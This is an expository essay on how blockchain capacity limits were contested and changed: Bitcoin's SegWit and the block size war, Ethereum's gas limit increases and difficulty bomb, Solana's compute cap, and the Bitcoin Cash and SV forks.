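SegWit, short for Segregated Witness, increased capacity by changing what counts towards the limit. Every Bitcoin payment includes a signature that proves the owner authorised it. Nodes need the signature to check the payment, but not to work out who owns which coins afterwards. SegWit moves signatures into a separate part of the block, called the witness, and puts a fingerprint of them in the main part so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

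Old nodes receive the block without its witness. Missing signatures would normally make the payments invalid, but SegWit locks coins with an instruction that old software reads as "anyone can spend this". Old nodes therefore accept the payments, while upgraded nodes require a valid signature.

Lombrozo, Lau and Wuille (2015), in *Segregated Witness (Consensus layer)*, replaced the limit in bytes with a limit on what they called block weight:

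weight = 3 × base size + total size ≤ 4,000,000

A block's base size is the number of bytes an old node receives, and its total size also includes the witness. Suppose Ada, the miner from the earlier examples, builds a block with 800,000 bytes of payment data and 800,000 bytes of signatures. Its base size is 800,000 and its total size is 1,600,000, so its weight is 3 × 800,000 + 1,600,000 = 4,000,000. That is exactly the maximum, so an upgraded node accepts the block. An old node receives only the 800,000 bytes of payment data, which is under its limit of one million, so it accepts the block too.

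The formula counts each ordinary byte four times and each witness byte once. A block with no SegWit payments is therefore still limited to 1 MB, and a block could approach 4 MB only if it were almost entirely witness data. Core's developers expected blocks of ordinary single-signature payments to reach 1.6 MB, the same size as Ada's block, and blocks in which every payment needed two signatures to reach 2 MB.

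An old node never receives a block larger than 1 MB, so the network formally kept the limit, but in practice it raised the limit because blocks could now carry more payments. Lombrozo and colleagues wrote openly that some constraints "could be bypassed with a soft fork" by moving data to a place old software does not check. This weakens the rule of thumb that loosening a limit requires everyone to upgrade, since a majority of miners can in effect loosen one if they find a way to put some of the data outside what old nodes measure.

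The method has drawbacks. An old node no longer checks the signatures on SegWit payments, so it relies on others to reject forged ones. The method also requires more complicated code than changing a single number would. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum who supported larger blocks at the time, argues in *Some reflections on the Bitcoin block size war* (2024) that a simple hard fork would have been better.

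SegWit also fixed a flaw that let other people change a transaction's identifier before the transaction entered a block. This made it safer to build systems such as the Lightning Network, which settle small payments outside the chain. Small-block supporters saw such systems as the right way for Bitcoin to grow, while many of their opponents saw them as an excuse for never raising the limit.

### Eight months of deadlock

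Miners could signal support for SegWit from 15 November 2016. Activation required 95% of blocks in a two-week period to signal support, so miners with slightly more than 5% of computing power could prevent it. In May and early June 2017, only about 30% of blocks did so, according to LearnBitcoin's *BIP 148 (UASF)*.

Some miners held out because they wanted the larger blocks they thought Hong Kong had promised them. In April 2017 the Core developer Gregory Maxwell suggested a less principled reason. A technique called AsicBoost let chips do the same mining with less computation, and SegWit would have disabled a covert version of it. Maxwell noted that a major manufacturer's chips appeared to support the technique. Bitmain, the manufacturer and a leading opponent of SegWit, admitted that its chips supported AsicBoost but denied using it on the main chain or opposing SegWit because of it. Lopp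 believes that the motive was real. LearnBitcoin's *The Block Size War*, which generally favours the small-block side, concludes that nobody publicly established who had used the technique.

Supporters of larger blocks now backed Bitcoin Unlimited, software with no fixed block size limit. Each miner and node operator chose the largest block they would accept, and the software's designers expected the network to converge on a common size. In March 2017 an attacker exploited a bug that let one malformed message crash a node, and the number of Unlimited nodes fell from about 780 to about 250.

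On 23 May the investment company Digital Currency Group announced a compromise that became known as the New York Agreement. Fifty-eight companies in 22 countries signed, claiming to represent 83% of mining power. Under the plan, called SegWit2x, the signatories would first activate SegWit with the support of 80% of miners instead of 95%, as CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's New Scaling 'Agreement'* reported. A few months later they would double the base size limit to 2 MB by hard fork, which would have let a block with Ada's mix of data grow to 3.2 MB. Bitcoin Core's developers, as a group, were not party to the agreement.

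### The users' deadline and the miners' answer

SegWit's supporters already had their own deadline of 1 August. Fry (2017), a pseudonymous developer, asked people in *Mandatory activation of segwit deployment* (BIP 148) to run nodes that, from that date, would reject every block not signalling for SegWit. Fry hoped the threat would persuade miners to activate SegWit before then.

BIP 148 threatened miners' income. If exchanges and merchants ran nodes that enforced it, a miner who refused to signal would earn coins that those businesses did not recognise. Because BIP 148 tightened the rules, old nodes would also accept its chain. If that chain ever gathered more work than the other, old nodes would switch to it, and every payment recorded only on the other chain would disappear.

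But the campaign was weaker than its supporters sometimes remember. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin's 'Independence Day'* counted 33 companies in favour, but they did not include Coinbase, Kraken or Blockchain, which were among the largest. Pieter Wuille, one of SegWit's designers, called BIP 148 unnecessarily risky, and Maxwell also opposed it. *BIP 148 support* (2017) requested that the deadline be built into Bitcoin Core. In the discussion, one developer pointed out that many businesses, miners and exchanges wanted SegWit but did not want to get it this way. Core did not adopt the proposal. If only one miner in ten had joined, the BIP 148 nodes would have followed a chain with a block every hour and forty minutes.

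Miners avoided the confrontation by adopting BIP 91, *Reduced threshold Segwit MASF* (Hilliard, 2017). Once 269 of 336 blocks signalled for it, or 80% over little more than two days, participating miners would reject any block that did not signal for SegWit. If eight of ten equal miners did this, the other two would have to signal for SegWit or lose all their income, so signalling would reach the original 95% threshold. As Bitcoin Magazine noted, the method was compatible with both the New York Agreement and BIP 148, so neither side had to concede.

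BIP 91 locked in on 21 July and took effect on 23 July, according to LearnBitcoin's *BIP 91*. By the users' deadline on 1 August, every block was already signalling for SegWit, so the BIP 148 nodes had nothing to reject. CoinDesk's *It's Official* (2017) reported that SegWit passed its 95% threshold on 8 August with all pools signalling. SegWit became active on 24 August.

LearnBitcoin credits the users' deadline with breaking the deadlock, while the organisers of SegWit2x credited their agreement. Their effects are hard to separate because both were in play at the same time. The deadline probably explains why miners acted in July, and the promise of a 2 MB hard fork probably explains why those who disliked SegWit accepted it. The users had not yet shown that they could beat a determined majority of miners, because most miners had been offered something they wanted.

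Some supporters of larger blocks did not trust that promise. On 1 August they copied the ledger and launched Bitcoin Cash, with 8 MB blocks and no SegWit. Most miners, developers and users stayed with the original chain.

### The cancellation of SegWit2x

The hard fork to 2 MB blocks was due around 16 November 2017. It was the test that could distinguish between the economic models of miners and of users.

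Exchanges had to decide what to call the two coins if the chain split, and two of the largest disagreed about whether miners could decide which one was bitcoin. Bitfinex announced that the coin under the existing rules would keep the name bitcoin even if the other chain had more computing power. Coinbase said it would eventually give the name to whichever chain had accumulated more work.

Bitfinex also let customers trade tokens that would each convert into one of the two coins, in effect futures on the split. The SegWit2x token traded far below the token for the existing rules. Its price reflected both what traders thought of larger blocks and the risk that the organisers would call off the fork, which would make the token worthless. A price of 0.2 bitcoin could mean that traders were sure of the fork and expected the coin to be worth 0.2, or that they gave the fork an even chance and expected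 the coin to be worth 0.4. Either way, they did not expect the support of most miners to make the SegWit2x coin the more valuable one.

A low price for the new coin makes such a majority hard to hold together. Suppose the new coin is worth 0.2 and the old one 0.8. Both chains begin with the same difficulty, so a miner earns four times as much on the old chain with the same equipment. Any miner who kept a promise to support the new chain would give up three quarters of its possible income.

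On 8 November Mike Belshe, BitGo's chief executive, called off the fork. "Unfortunately, it is clear that we have not built sufficient consensus," he wrote in an email that Bitcoin Magazine's *NO2X* quotes. The email's signatories included Garzik, who had written the SegWit2x software, and Jihan Wu, the co-founder of Bitmain. CryptoCoinsNews noted that Barry Silbert, whose company had organised the agreement, did not sign. Bitcoin's price jumped to almost $8,000 on the news, according to Finance Magnates. Investors may have been relieved that there would be no split, so the jump is weak evidence of what block size they wanted.

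### What the limit cost

When blocks are full, users compete for space by offering higher fees. If 300,000 transactions arrive each day and only 200,000 fit, the queue grows by 100,000 a day until enough people raise their bids or give up. A higher fee can get one person's transaction processed sooner, but only by delaying someone else's.

Fees rose steeply at the end of 2017, when a speculative boom brought in new users. Valve, which owns the games shop Steam, stopped accepting bitcoin on 6 December, saying that fees had reached almost $20 per transaction, compared with about 20 cents when it first accepted the currency. Later that month the average fee passed $50, and people who offered much less could wait days for a payment to go through. A $50 fee hardly matters to someone moving $100,000, but it makes small purchases such as lunch impractical. Buterin blames rising fees for much of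 the decline in bitcoin's use in a Berlin neighbourhood where many restaurants had accepted it.

The 1 MB rule was only partly responsible for this. SegWit was already active, but Morgan found that in mid-November only about 10% of transactions used it and the average block was not much larger than 1.1 MB. If everyone had switched, blocks could have carried roughly 45% more. Wallets and exchanges, including some that had complained about the limit, were slow to upgrade. By October 2026 more than 95% of payments were spending SegWit coins, according to LearnBitcoin's *SegWit (Segregated Witness, BIP 141)*.

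Payment companies and exchanges had a more direct interest in larger blocks than miners did, because their income grew with the number of customers. Buterin estimates that the elasticity of demand for transactions is close to 1, so doubling capacity would roughly halve the fee. For example, a miner would earn $20,000 from a block with 2,000 transactions at $10 each, and the same from one with 4,000 at $5 each. A miner who alone could produce larger blocks would profit, but miners as a group would collect about the same in fees. Their main financial reason for wanting larger blocks was the hope that more users would raise the price of the coin.

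### What each group could do alone

| Group | What most of it wanted | What it could do alone | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miners | Larger blocks, if slow connections could carry them | Hold up SegWit with slightly over 5% of computing power, or tighten a rule with a majority | Make anyone accept or buy coins from oversized blocks |
| Core developers | SegWit, with small blocks for the time being | Keep a higher limit out of the standard program | Activate SegWit, or stop others from writing rival software |
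| Exchanges | More capacity without a disruptive split | Choose which coins to list and what to call them | Create lasting demand for a coin that customers did not want |
| Payment firms | Cheap and reliable payments | Endorse rival software, or stop accepting bitcoin | Lower the fees on the chain |
| Node operators | The ability to check the chain cheaply, though many also wanted lower fees | Reject blocks that broke their rules | Produce blocks, or make a coin valuable by running more nodes |

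The groups overlapped, and none was unanimous. The exchanges Bitfinex and Coinbase used different tests to decide which chain to call Bitcoin, and Dashjr supported BIP 148 while other Core developers opposed it.

### Why the larger limit failed

The organisers cancelled SegWit2x before users' nodes could reject the miners' larger blocks, as they rejected Ada's oversized one. The most popular explanation is still that the nodes defeated the miners. Nodes also could not have made the old coin valuable by themselves. They mattered because exchanges, merchants and large holders used them, and the token prices suggest that enough of these users would have kept the old coin.

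Enforcement by nodes and miners' pursuit of price therefore seem to be parts of the same explanation. Nodes kept the old coin in existence, its price gave miners a reason to produce it, and miners who expected this had no reason to leave. That fits Abadi and Brunnermeier's model, in which miners follow users, better than Biais and colleagues' model, in which a coin's value depends on how many miners are behind it. Under the second model, the SegWit2x coin should have been worth more, because it had the support of 83% of mining power. This evidence is limited because the 83% was the signatories' own figure from May, and miners never had to choose between the two coins. Biais and colleagues could also reply that miners had come to expect each other to stay with the old coin. But if so, something outside mining set those expectations, despite a large majority's public promise to support SegWit2x.

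Core's developers could in effect veto changes to their own program, and this power mattered because pools such as BTCChina were cautious. Notland and colleagues note that few people outside a small group of developers can judge whether a change is safe, so miners and companies tend to trust the developers they know. But Core's developers could not veto changes to the whole network or impose their own. Core could not activate SegWit for eight months, and others finally did it by means that some of its leading developers had advised against.

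Buterin puts more weight on the challengers' mistakes. He describes Bitcoin Classic's code as poor and Unlimited's design as needlessly complicated, and says the larger-block side failed for a long time to understand the need for "wipeout protection". Raising the block limit, unlike lowering it, leaves the other chain's blocks valid, so without this protection, nodes with a 2 MB limit would abandon their own chain if the 1 MB chain overtook it.

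Suppose seven of ten equally powerful miners build 2 MB blocks. After 100 blocks in total, their chain leads by 70 to 30. Three of them then return to small blocks, leaving four miners against six. The small-block chain catches up after another 200 blocks in total, which take about a day and a half at the usual pace, and each chain then has 150. One more block puts the small-block chain ahead, and all the payments made only on the larger-block chain vanish. A rule that makes each chain invalid to the other's nodes prevents this, and Bitcoin Cash adopted one.

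This danger would have deterred sensible businesses, and the crashes of March 2017 would probably have added to their doubts. Buterin thinks the larger-block side fell into a trap, in which most competent engineers had joined the other side and those who remained spent their effort on protest instead of learning to build. Incompetence explains Unlimited's failure better than SegWit2x's, though. SegWit2x's organisers had experienced developers and most of the industry behind them, and they said they stopped because they lacked support.

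Forum moderation is the hardest influence to measure. In August 2015 Theymos, who ran the main Bitcoin forum on Reddit, declared that Bitcoin XT was a different currency and that discussion of it was off topic. Moderators deleted posts that supported larger blocks and changed the page's design to hide the deletions. Theymos said that if nine in ten users found the policy intolerable, they should leave. Many users left and set up a rival forum.

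Lopp doubts that moderation decided the result, because both sides argued for years on Twitter, YouTube and elsewhere. The companies and pools behind the New York Agreement certainly knew the case for larger blocks. But even if moderation changed no executive's mind, it may have shaped what newcomers regarded as the real Bitcoin, and their preferences helped determine the price.

### Two histories of the same dispute

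Jonathan Bier's book *The Blocksize War* treats the outcome as a victory for users over miners and companies that tried to change the rules without users' consent. Roger Ver and Steve Patterson, in *Hijacking Bitcoin*, argue that a small group of developers and forum owners turned a system for cheap payments into a store of value. Each side also accused the other of hiding a commercial motive. Bier's side pointed to Bitmain and AsicBoost, and Ver's side to Blockstream, a company that employed several Core developers and planned to sell services that people would need more if blocks stayed small.

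Bier gives the better account of why the attempts failed, and the end of SegWit2x supports him: an alliance with money, equipment and famous names could not change the rule. Ver and Patterson are right that keeping the limit made Bitcoin much less useful for everyday payments. The people who lost most from this were also users. Buterin complains that small-block supporters always appealed to "users" without saying how to count them, while rejecting computing power, company statements and social media opinion as measures. Token prices offered another measure, but they gave more weight to people with more money, so a large investor outweighed thousands of people who wanted to make small purchases. Bier concedes that the small-block side's win did not prove it right about the size, and that a moderate increase might have kept more merchants.

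A moderate increase was possible. Adam Back, the president of Blockstream, had proposed moving to 2 MB, then 4 MB, then 8 MB, and Maxwell wrote in December 2015 that such steps could become acceptable as the technology improved. Buterin mainly blames the larger-block side for losing that chance, because it went from asking for a specific limit to rejecting almost any limit. But both attempts at a deal also failed because nobody could guarantee them. The developers who met in Hong Kong could not commit Bitcoin Core to the deal, and the companies that met in New York had no authority over the people who would have to accept the new coin.

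## Blockchains that raised or removed their limits

Ethereum's validators can raise their chain's limit without a summit in Hong Kong or New York, because whoever produces a block can move the gas limit by up to 1/1024. At 45 million gas the first step up is about 44,000. If every producer votes for 60 million, the number of blocks needed is

n = ln(60/45) / ln(1 + 1/1024) ≈ 295

At one block every 12 seconds, that takes 59 minutes.

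The limit rises more slowly when validators disagree. If 60% want 60 million and 40% want 45 million, most of the votes cancel out and the rise takes about 1,475 blocks, or five hours. With 51% in favour, the limit still reaches 60 million, but it takes about two days. With 49%, it does not rise. Ordinary nodes accept any limit that validators reach by permitted steps, so an operator who opposes an increase cannot rely on their node to reject the larger blocks, as a Bitcoin node rejects oversized ones.

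The vote can also lower the limit. *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems* (2026) describes a 2016 attack that filled Ethereum's blocks with an operation that cost too little for the disk reading it caused, which made the blocks slow to process. Miners, who produced Ethereum's blocks at the time, responded by voting the limit down.

### The plateau at 30 million

The Block and The Defiant both correctly report that Ethereum's block gas limit doubled in 2021, from 15 to 30 million, but the doubling overstates the change. Ethereum had just adopted a fee system designed to keep blocks half full on average, so the new target of 15 million equalled the old capacity. Blocks could hold more during bursts of activity, but the network could not process more over a day.

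The limit then stayed near 30 million until February 2025. *Transaction Costs and Speed in the Ethereum Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the median block in this period used less gas than the target. The fee rises after every block above the target and falls after every block below it, which keeps average use near the target however many people want to transact. Unmet demand therefore raises the fee rather than average use, so the median doesn't show whether users needed more room.

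In January 2024 Buterin recommended a limit of 40 million during an online question session, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin endorses raising Ethereum gas limit by 33%* (2024). Two months later the developers Eric Connor and Mariano Conti started the "pump the gas" campaign, which urged validators and the makers of Ethereum's software to adopt the same limit. Unchained reported their estimate that fees on the main chain would fall by 15% to 33%. This is plausible, because a third more capacity would cut the price by a quarter if total spending on fees stayed constant, as Buterin's estimate for Bitcoin implies.

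Almost another year passed before the limit moved. By then some campaigners wanted 60 million, and the developers Toni, Marek and colleagues explained in *On Increasing the Block Gas Limit* why that was unsafe. Under a separate rule, nodes do not pass on any block message larger than 10 MiB, about 10.5 million bytes. After overheads, this leaves 10,127,208 bytes for transactions. Data used as little as 4 gas per byte, so a block could reach that size at about 40.5 million gas. At 60 million, someone could have filled a block with 15 MB of such data. The block would have been valid, but nodes would not have passed it on, and the validator who produced it would have missed its turn.

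The developers suggested a limit of 36 million gas until Pectra, an upgrade planned for 2025 that would increase the gas charged for transactions consisting mostly of data. At Pectra's minimum of 10 gas per byte, a limit of 60 million gas would allow at most 6 MB of data.

Validators took the advice, and support for a gas limit of 36 million passed 50% on 3 February 2025. The limit rose to 45 million that July. It reached 60 million on 25 November, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M* (2025).

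### The tests before each increase

No rule required anyone to test a higher limit first. The tests mattered because most validators follow the developers' recommendations, and many use their software's default limit.

The main constraint is time, because validators vote on each new block no later than four seconds into its 12-second slot. A block that takes longer to arrive and check may lose their votes. *Gas limit increase*, an early testing plan, distinguished this short-term constraint from slower problems, such as growth in the data that every node must store. Ethereum had five programs for processing transactions and five for reaching agreement, and operators could pair them freely, so the plan called for testing all 25 combinations. Tests would start on small private networks and move to temporary copies of the live chain. According to the plan, they might still miss an unusually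 slow transaction that an attacker could discover.

Before Ethereum raised its limit to 45 million gas per block, *Scaling Ethereum*, by the Ethereum Foundation's ethPandaOps team, reported that all major programs processed the worst blocks in under three seconds and that 99.5% of nodes accepted blocks within four. The team wanted every program to process at least 20 million gas per second, even on the slowest operations. At that speed, a 45 million gas block takes 2.25 seconds and a 60 million gas block takes three. The team estimated that the network could handle at most 80 million gas per block at that speed, but processing such a block would take all four seconds, leaving no time to send it across the network.

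*Gas limit plan post Berlinterop* listed one obstacle to raising the gas limit to 60 million. Modular exponentiation, an arithmetic operation used in cryptography, took too long for its price, so developers had to make it faster or more expensive. The plan listed more obstacles to 100 million, including slow writes to large databases and the time a new node needs to catch up.

Developers had meanwhile run two public test networks, Sepolia and Hoodi, with a gas limit of 60 million for two weeks in May 2025. On Sepolia, 90% of the fullest blocks reached at least one monitoring node within 0.68 seconds, and on Hoodi within 1.02 seconds. ethPandaOps' *60M Gas Limit on Sepolia & Hoodi* extended the trend and estimated that nodes would miss the four-second deadline at 151 million gas on Sepolia and 832 million on Hoodi. Sepolia holds more account and contract data, which may explain the gap. The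 live network holds far more than either, so the Hoodi figure is not very reassuring.

About 153,000 validators were already voting for a limit of 60 million at the time, but they were only around 15% of the total, too few to raise it. *EIP-7935* (Gold, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2025) proposed making 60 million the default in all the main programs by the release of Fusaka, the upgrade due that December. Makers of the programs had struggled to coordinate such changes before. A majority of validators were voting for 60 million about a week before Fusaka took effect.

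Fusaka also added a limit of 2²⁴ gas, or about 16.8 million, on any one transaction (Wahrstätter, 2025, *Fusaka Update*). A single transaction could previously fill a block, but it can now use at most 28% of a 60 million gas block. Smaller transactions are easier to process in parallel, so this limit prepared the network for further increases in the block gas limit.

### The 200 million target

In late April 2026, just over 100 Ethereum developers met in Svalbard and settled on 200 million as the minimum limit they expected after the next upgrade, Glamsterdam. Beiko (2026), in *Soldøgn Interop Recap*, attributes this to design changes. A new timetable within each slot gives nodes longer to process a block. Each block will also include a list of the data it touches, so that nodes can process several transactions at once. A proposal called EIP-8037 raises the price of adding permanent data,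 to stop the higher limit from enlarging every node's database. Kim reports that a developer on the upgrade known as Potuz dismissed the figure as too conservative and expected a much higher one.

The price change caused the main delay. A plain transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency, has always cost 21,000 gas. Under the new rules, it costs more if the recipient's account does not exist yet, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the Platåberget Testnet* (2026). Many contracts, the programs that run on the chain, rely on the old prices. If a contract passes on exactly enough gas for a task under the old prices, the task may now fail.

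Glamsterdam started on Sepolia on 6 October 2026, and the Hoodi test at 200 million gas was due on 26 October. Developers called off the Hoodi test four days beforehand to study how EIP-8037 would affect existing contracts, according to Chowdhary's *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim* (2026). Two auditing firms then identified about 200 categories of contract that might be affected. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Gas Proposals Could Affect About 200 Contract Categories* (2026) reported that removing the price changes could delay the upgrade by four to six months.

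On 26 November the developers decided to keep them. The reviews had reportedly found nothing critical, and the Hoodi test is now set for 15 December (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*). The live network remains at 60 million and has no date for the upgrade. Glamsterdam will not impose a limit of 200 million. The Defiant notes that validators will still have to vote for that limit.

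### Erosion or better technology

So far, the processing speed these increases require does not seem to have made a node harder to run. The four-second deadline stayed in place throughout 2025 while the programs became faster. The effect on storage is harder to judge. *Protocol Update 001* (Dietrichs, Beiko and van der Wijden, 2025) reports that nodes saved 300 to 500 GB by discarding old history, and that a full node could fit comfortably on a 2 TB disk. But nodes save that space only once, and a higher limit lets the stored data grow faster every year.

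A critic who replied to Toni and colleagues thought the requirements were already too high for ordinary users, and complained that nobody had agreed what sort of computer a node should run on. This seems right, because without such a standard developers can show that a higher limit will not break the network, but not that it still suits the people the limit exists for. Dietrichs and colleagues also announced 100 million as their goal before anyone had solved the known problems at that level, so the testers were working for an organisation that wanted a particular answer. The delay in October 2026 is some evidence that they would still stop if they found a problem.

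Ethereum's limit mostly tracked better technology, at least for speed. Its developers would gladly raise the limit if extra capacity had no drawbacks, which makes it more like Anthropic's weekly usage limits than the company's block on biology. The increases are therefore poor evidence that commercial pressure defeats safety limits. The refusal to jump straight to 60 million is more informative, because validators could have outvoted the developers, yet most waited nearly a year for the upgrade and the tests. They gave up fairly little by waiting, though, since the developers had promised higher limits.

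Some developers do not want to depend on that restraint. One argument in the discussion of Busa's proposal for scheduled gas limits was that a popular default or a few large operators could push the network to an untested level. Opponents replied that validators had always followed advice on safe limits, and that a vote lets them cut the limit immediately during an attack, whereas changing a scheduled limit would require more than two thirds of validators to adopt new software. One opponent also feared that developers, once in control of the limit, would keep capacity low, as Bitcoin's developers had, and never give up that control. Several participants preferred a compromise in which each upgrade would set a maximum and validators would vote on the limit below it.

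### The difficulty bomb

Ethereum's founders also tried a limit that would tighten by itself. They planned to replace miners with validators, and they worried that miners would refuse to give up their income. In 2015 they added a term to the formula for the difficulty of mining:

extra difficulty = 2^(⌊block number / 100,000⌋ − 2)

The extra difficulty doubles every 100,000 blocks, or roughly every two weeks. It is too small to notice for a long time, then quickly slows the chain until blocks almost stop. Anyone who wanted to keep using Ethereum would have to install new software, and the developers expected that software to contain the switch to validators.

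But new software could also postpone the bomb, which happened six times.

| Upgrade | Date | Why people agreed to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantium | October 2017 | Blocks had slowed to about 30 seconds, and the validator system was not ready |
| Constantinople | February 2019 | The system needed at least another year |
| Muir Glacier | January 2020 | The slowdown returned sooner than developers had expected, and blocks took about 17 seconds instead of 13 |
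| London | August 2021 | Developers wanted normal blocks until December, when they expected another upgrade |
| Arrow Glacier | December 2021 | The switch had slipped into 2022 |
| Gray Glacier | June 2022 | Final testing needed a few more months |

Each upgrade made the software use a block number lower than the real one in the formula. Byzantium subtracted three million from the real number, which divided the extra difficulty by 2³⁰, or about a billion. Byzantium and Constantinople also cut the reward for each block, from five ether to three and then to two, to spare coin holders extra inflation when blocks sped up again.

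These hard forks passed easily because nobody had a reason to defend the deadline when it arrived. Proof of stake was unfinished, so enforcing the difficulty bomb would have hurt users, miners and developers.

Ethereum switched from miners to validators in September 2022. The difficulty bomb may have helped, because developers had to justify every delay and miners could not keep the old chain running without changing its software. But it could not stop miners from leaving, since they could remove the bomb from their own copy of the software. Ethereum Classic removed it in 2018, and so did the miners who launched EthereumPoW after the switch.

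### The reversal of the DAO theft

Many early Ethereum users assumed that nobody could undo what a contract had done. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by an Ethereum contract, and took about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million. The fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to act.

On 20 July most of the network adopted a hard fork that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal vote weighted by coin holdings, about 87% had supported the change, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether. Investors had put roughly 14% of the currency into The DAO, so many influential people stood to lose money. The dissenters kept the old rule by staying on Ethereum Classic.

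Breaking a rule once made it possible to consider doing so again, but supporters still had to persuade nearly everybody. In November 2017 a bug froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and its developers asked for a similar rescue. Holders of about 55% of the coins counted in another informal vote opposed it, and the money is still frozen. This time the losses were concentrated in fewer hands, no thief was about to escape with the funds, and people had already seen a split.

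### Solana's cap on computation

Solana, a blockchain built for speed, produces a block about every 0.4 seconds and measures computation in "compute units", its equivalent of gas. During 2025, developers raised the cap per block from 48 million units to 50 million and then to 60 million. Another proposal, SIMD-0286, would raise it to 100 million. Developers write the new cap into the software, and it takes effect once validators with enough deposited coins are running that version, whereas Ethereum's validators raise their limit in small steps from block to block.

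In September 2025, developers of Firedancer, a program for running Solana validators, proposed in SIMD-0370 to remove the cap, but only after Alpenglow, a redesign of how validators agree on blocks. They argued that the cap would then be unnecessary, because validators who could not process a block in time would vote to skip it and its producer would lose the reward. This would discourage producers from exceeding what other validators could handle and give everyone a reason to buy faster machines.

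The weakness is that "others" need not mean everyone, because under Alpenglow a block can become final with the votes of 60% of deposited coins. If validators with 60% of the coins buy expensive hardware, they can approve blocks that the remaining 40% cannot process. The slower validators lose income and may quit, after which the fastest of those remaining can repeat the process. A fixed cap prevents this by making the pace a collective decision. At the end of 2025 the cap was still 60 million. Solana had raised its limit with little resistance, but the proposal to remove it had not yet succeeded.

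### Bitcoin Cash and Bitcoin SV

The people who founded Bitcoin Cash in 2017 had left Bitcoin to get larger blocks, so they had little trouble agreeing to enlarge them again. In May 2018 they raised the limit from 8 MB to 32 MB by hard fork. Since May 2024 an algorithm has adjusted the limit, raising it when blocks fill up. The limit can at most roughly double in a year and never falls below 32 MB.

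Bitcoin Cash's supporters agreed on the direction but still argued about other things. In November 2018 one faction wanted 128 MB blocks and a return to what it considered Bitcoin's original design, while the other wanted different technical changes. The chain split, and the first faction's coin became Bitcoin SV. Bitcoin Cash split again two years later, when the developers of its main program tried to direct 8% of mining rewards to a development fund. Most miners refused, and the developers' version became a separate currency, now called eCash. Brunnermeier and Abadi warned about this kind of repeated splitting.

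Bitcoin SV raised its block size limit to 2 GB in 2019. In February 2020 it removed the fixed limit, and miners have chosen their own maximum since then. They have occasionally produced blocks of around 2 GB. If every block were that size, the chain would grow by about 105,000 GB a year, which almost no individual could afford to store. Bitcoin SV's supporters accept this because they expect a small number of professional miners to keep the full record.

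Neither chain took much business from Bitcoin. Bitcoin Cash's average block has usually been far below 1 MB, so most of its traffic would have fitted under the limit its founders rejected. A 200 KB block, for example, fills about 0.6% of a 32 MB limit. Bitcoin SV has carried much more data, but much of it came from a few applications that recorded things such as weather readings at almost no cost. This usage is weak evidence of how much space people would buy at prices high enough to support miners.

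Bitcoin, Bitcoin Cash and Bitcoin SV have similar numbers of coins, so their prices are a fair guide to their relative total values. Bitcoin Cash traded above 0.2 bitcoin at its peak in late 2017. At the end of 2025 it traded below 0.01 bitcoin, and Bitcoin SV traded at about 0.0002. More than 20,000 Bitcoin nodes were publicly reachable in 2025, compared with roughly a thousand or fewer for Bitcoin Cash and far fewer still for Bitcoin SV.

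The comparison doesn't show that Bitcoin was right to keep small blocks, because Bitcoin Cash began without the Bitcoin name or most of the users. It could easily have lost to the better-known coin even if its limit was better. Bitcoin SV had further handicaps. Its most prominent backer, Craig Wright, said he was Satoshi Nakamoto, a claim that an English court rejected in 2024. Several exchanges dropped the coin in 2019 because of Wright's conduct, and in 2021 attackers repeatedly rewrote recent blocks.

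Bitcoin Cash has also done little to test the small-block side's main prediction, which was about the cost of running a node. Nearly empty blocks add almost nothing to that cost, so the low number of nodes probably reflects a lack of interest in the coin. Testing what larger blocks would have done to Bitcoin would require a chain with Bitcoin's users and a higher limit, and SegWit2x was the last serious attempt to create one.

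An old limit can become safer when the people dissatisfied with it leave. This happened to Bitcoin in 2017, when many of the people most determined to change its limit left. The table compares the cases.

| Limit | Who can lift it | Pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum's gas limit | A majority of validators, who usually follow developers' advice | High fees, a public campaign and the developers' own plans for growth | Raised from 30 to 60 million in 2025; 200 million awaiting tests and a vote |
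| Ethereum's difficulty bomb | Nearly everyone, by hard fork | Slowing blocks while the replacement was unfinished | Raised, in effect, by six postponements; obsolete since 2022 |
| Ethereum's rule against reversing contracts | Nearly everyone, by hard fork | Investors' losses and a deadline of a few weeks | Set aside once, in 2016; kept on Ethereum Classic and in the Parity case |
| Solana's compute cap | Developers, with validators who install their software | Competition on speed | Raised from 48 to 60 million in 2025; removal proposed |
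| Bitcoin Cash's block size limit | Nearly everyone, by hard fork; an algorithm since 2024 | The founders' wish for cheap payments, with little actual demand | Raised from 8 MB to at least 32 MB |
| Bitcoin SV's block size limit | Each miner, since 2020 | The backers' belief in unlimited growth | Raised, then removed |

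## Bitcoin's dispute over stored data, 2025 to 2026

Many of the people who wanted larger Bitcoin blocks left in 2017, and the next big dispute was about what people put in the blocks. A Bitcoin transaction can carry data unrelated to payment, such as a small picture or the digital fingerprint of a document. The simplest place for it is an OP_RETURN output, which holds data and no spendable coins.

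For years, Bitcoin Core by default passed on a transaction only if it had at most one OP_RETURN output and that output was no larger than 83 bytes. Three of those bytes were instructions, which left 80 for data. That is enough for a document's 32-byte fingerprint but too little for most pictures.

The limit was only a default setting, so a block could still validly include transactions that exceeded it. *Relax OP_RETURN standardness restrictions* (Poinsot, 2025) lists three purposes for such settings: guarding against attacks, keeping room for upgrades and discouraging some uses. A default suited the last purpose because developers could discourage storing large amounts of data without getting the whole network to agree on a ban.

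### How users and miners got round the default

People who wanted to store pictures could put them elsewhere in a transaction. *Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (Ohm, 2025) dates this trend to 2022, when people first exploited inscriptions. An inscription puts data in the witness, the part of a block that SegWit created for signatures, preceded by an instruction that makes nodes skip the data.

SegWit's discount for witness data also made inscriptions cheap. A 10,000-byte picture uses 10,000 units of block space as an inscription and 40,000 in an OP_RETURN output, so anyone storing something large would have preferred an inscription even without the 80-byte limit.

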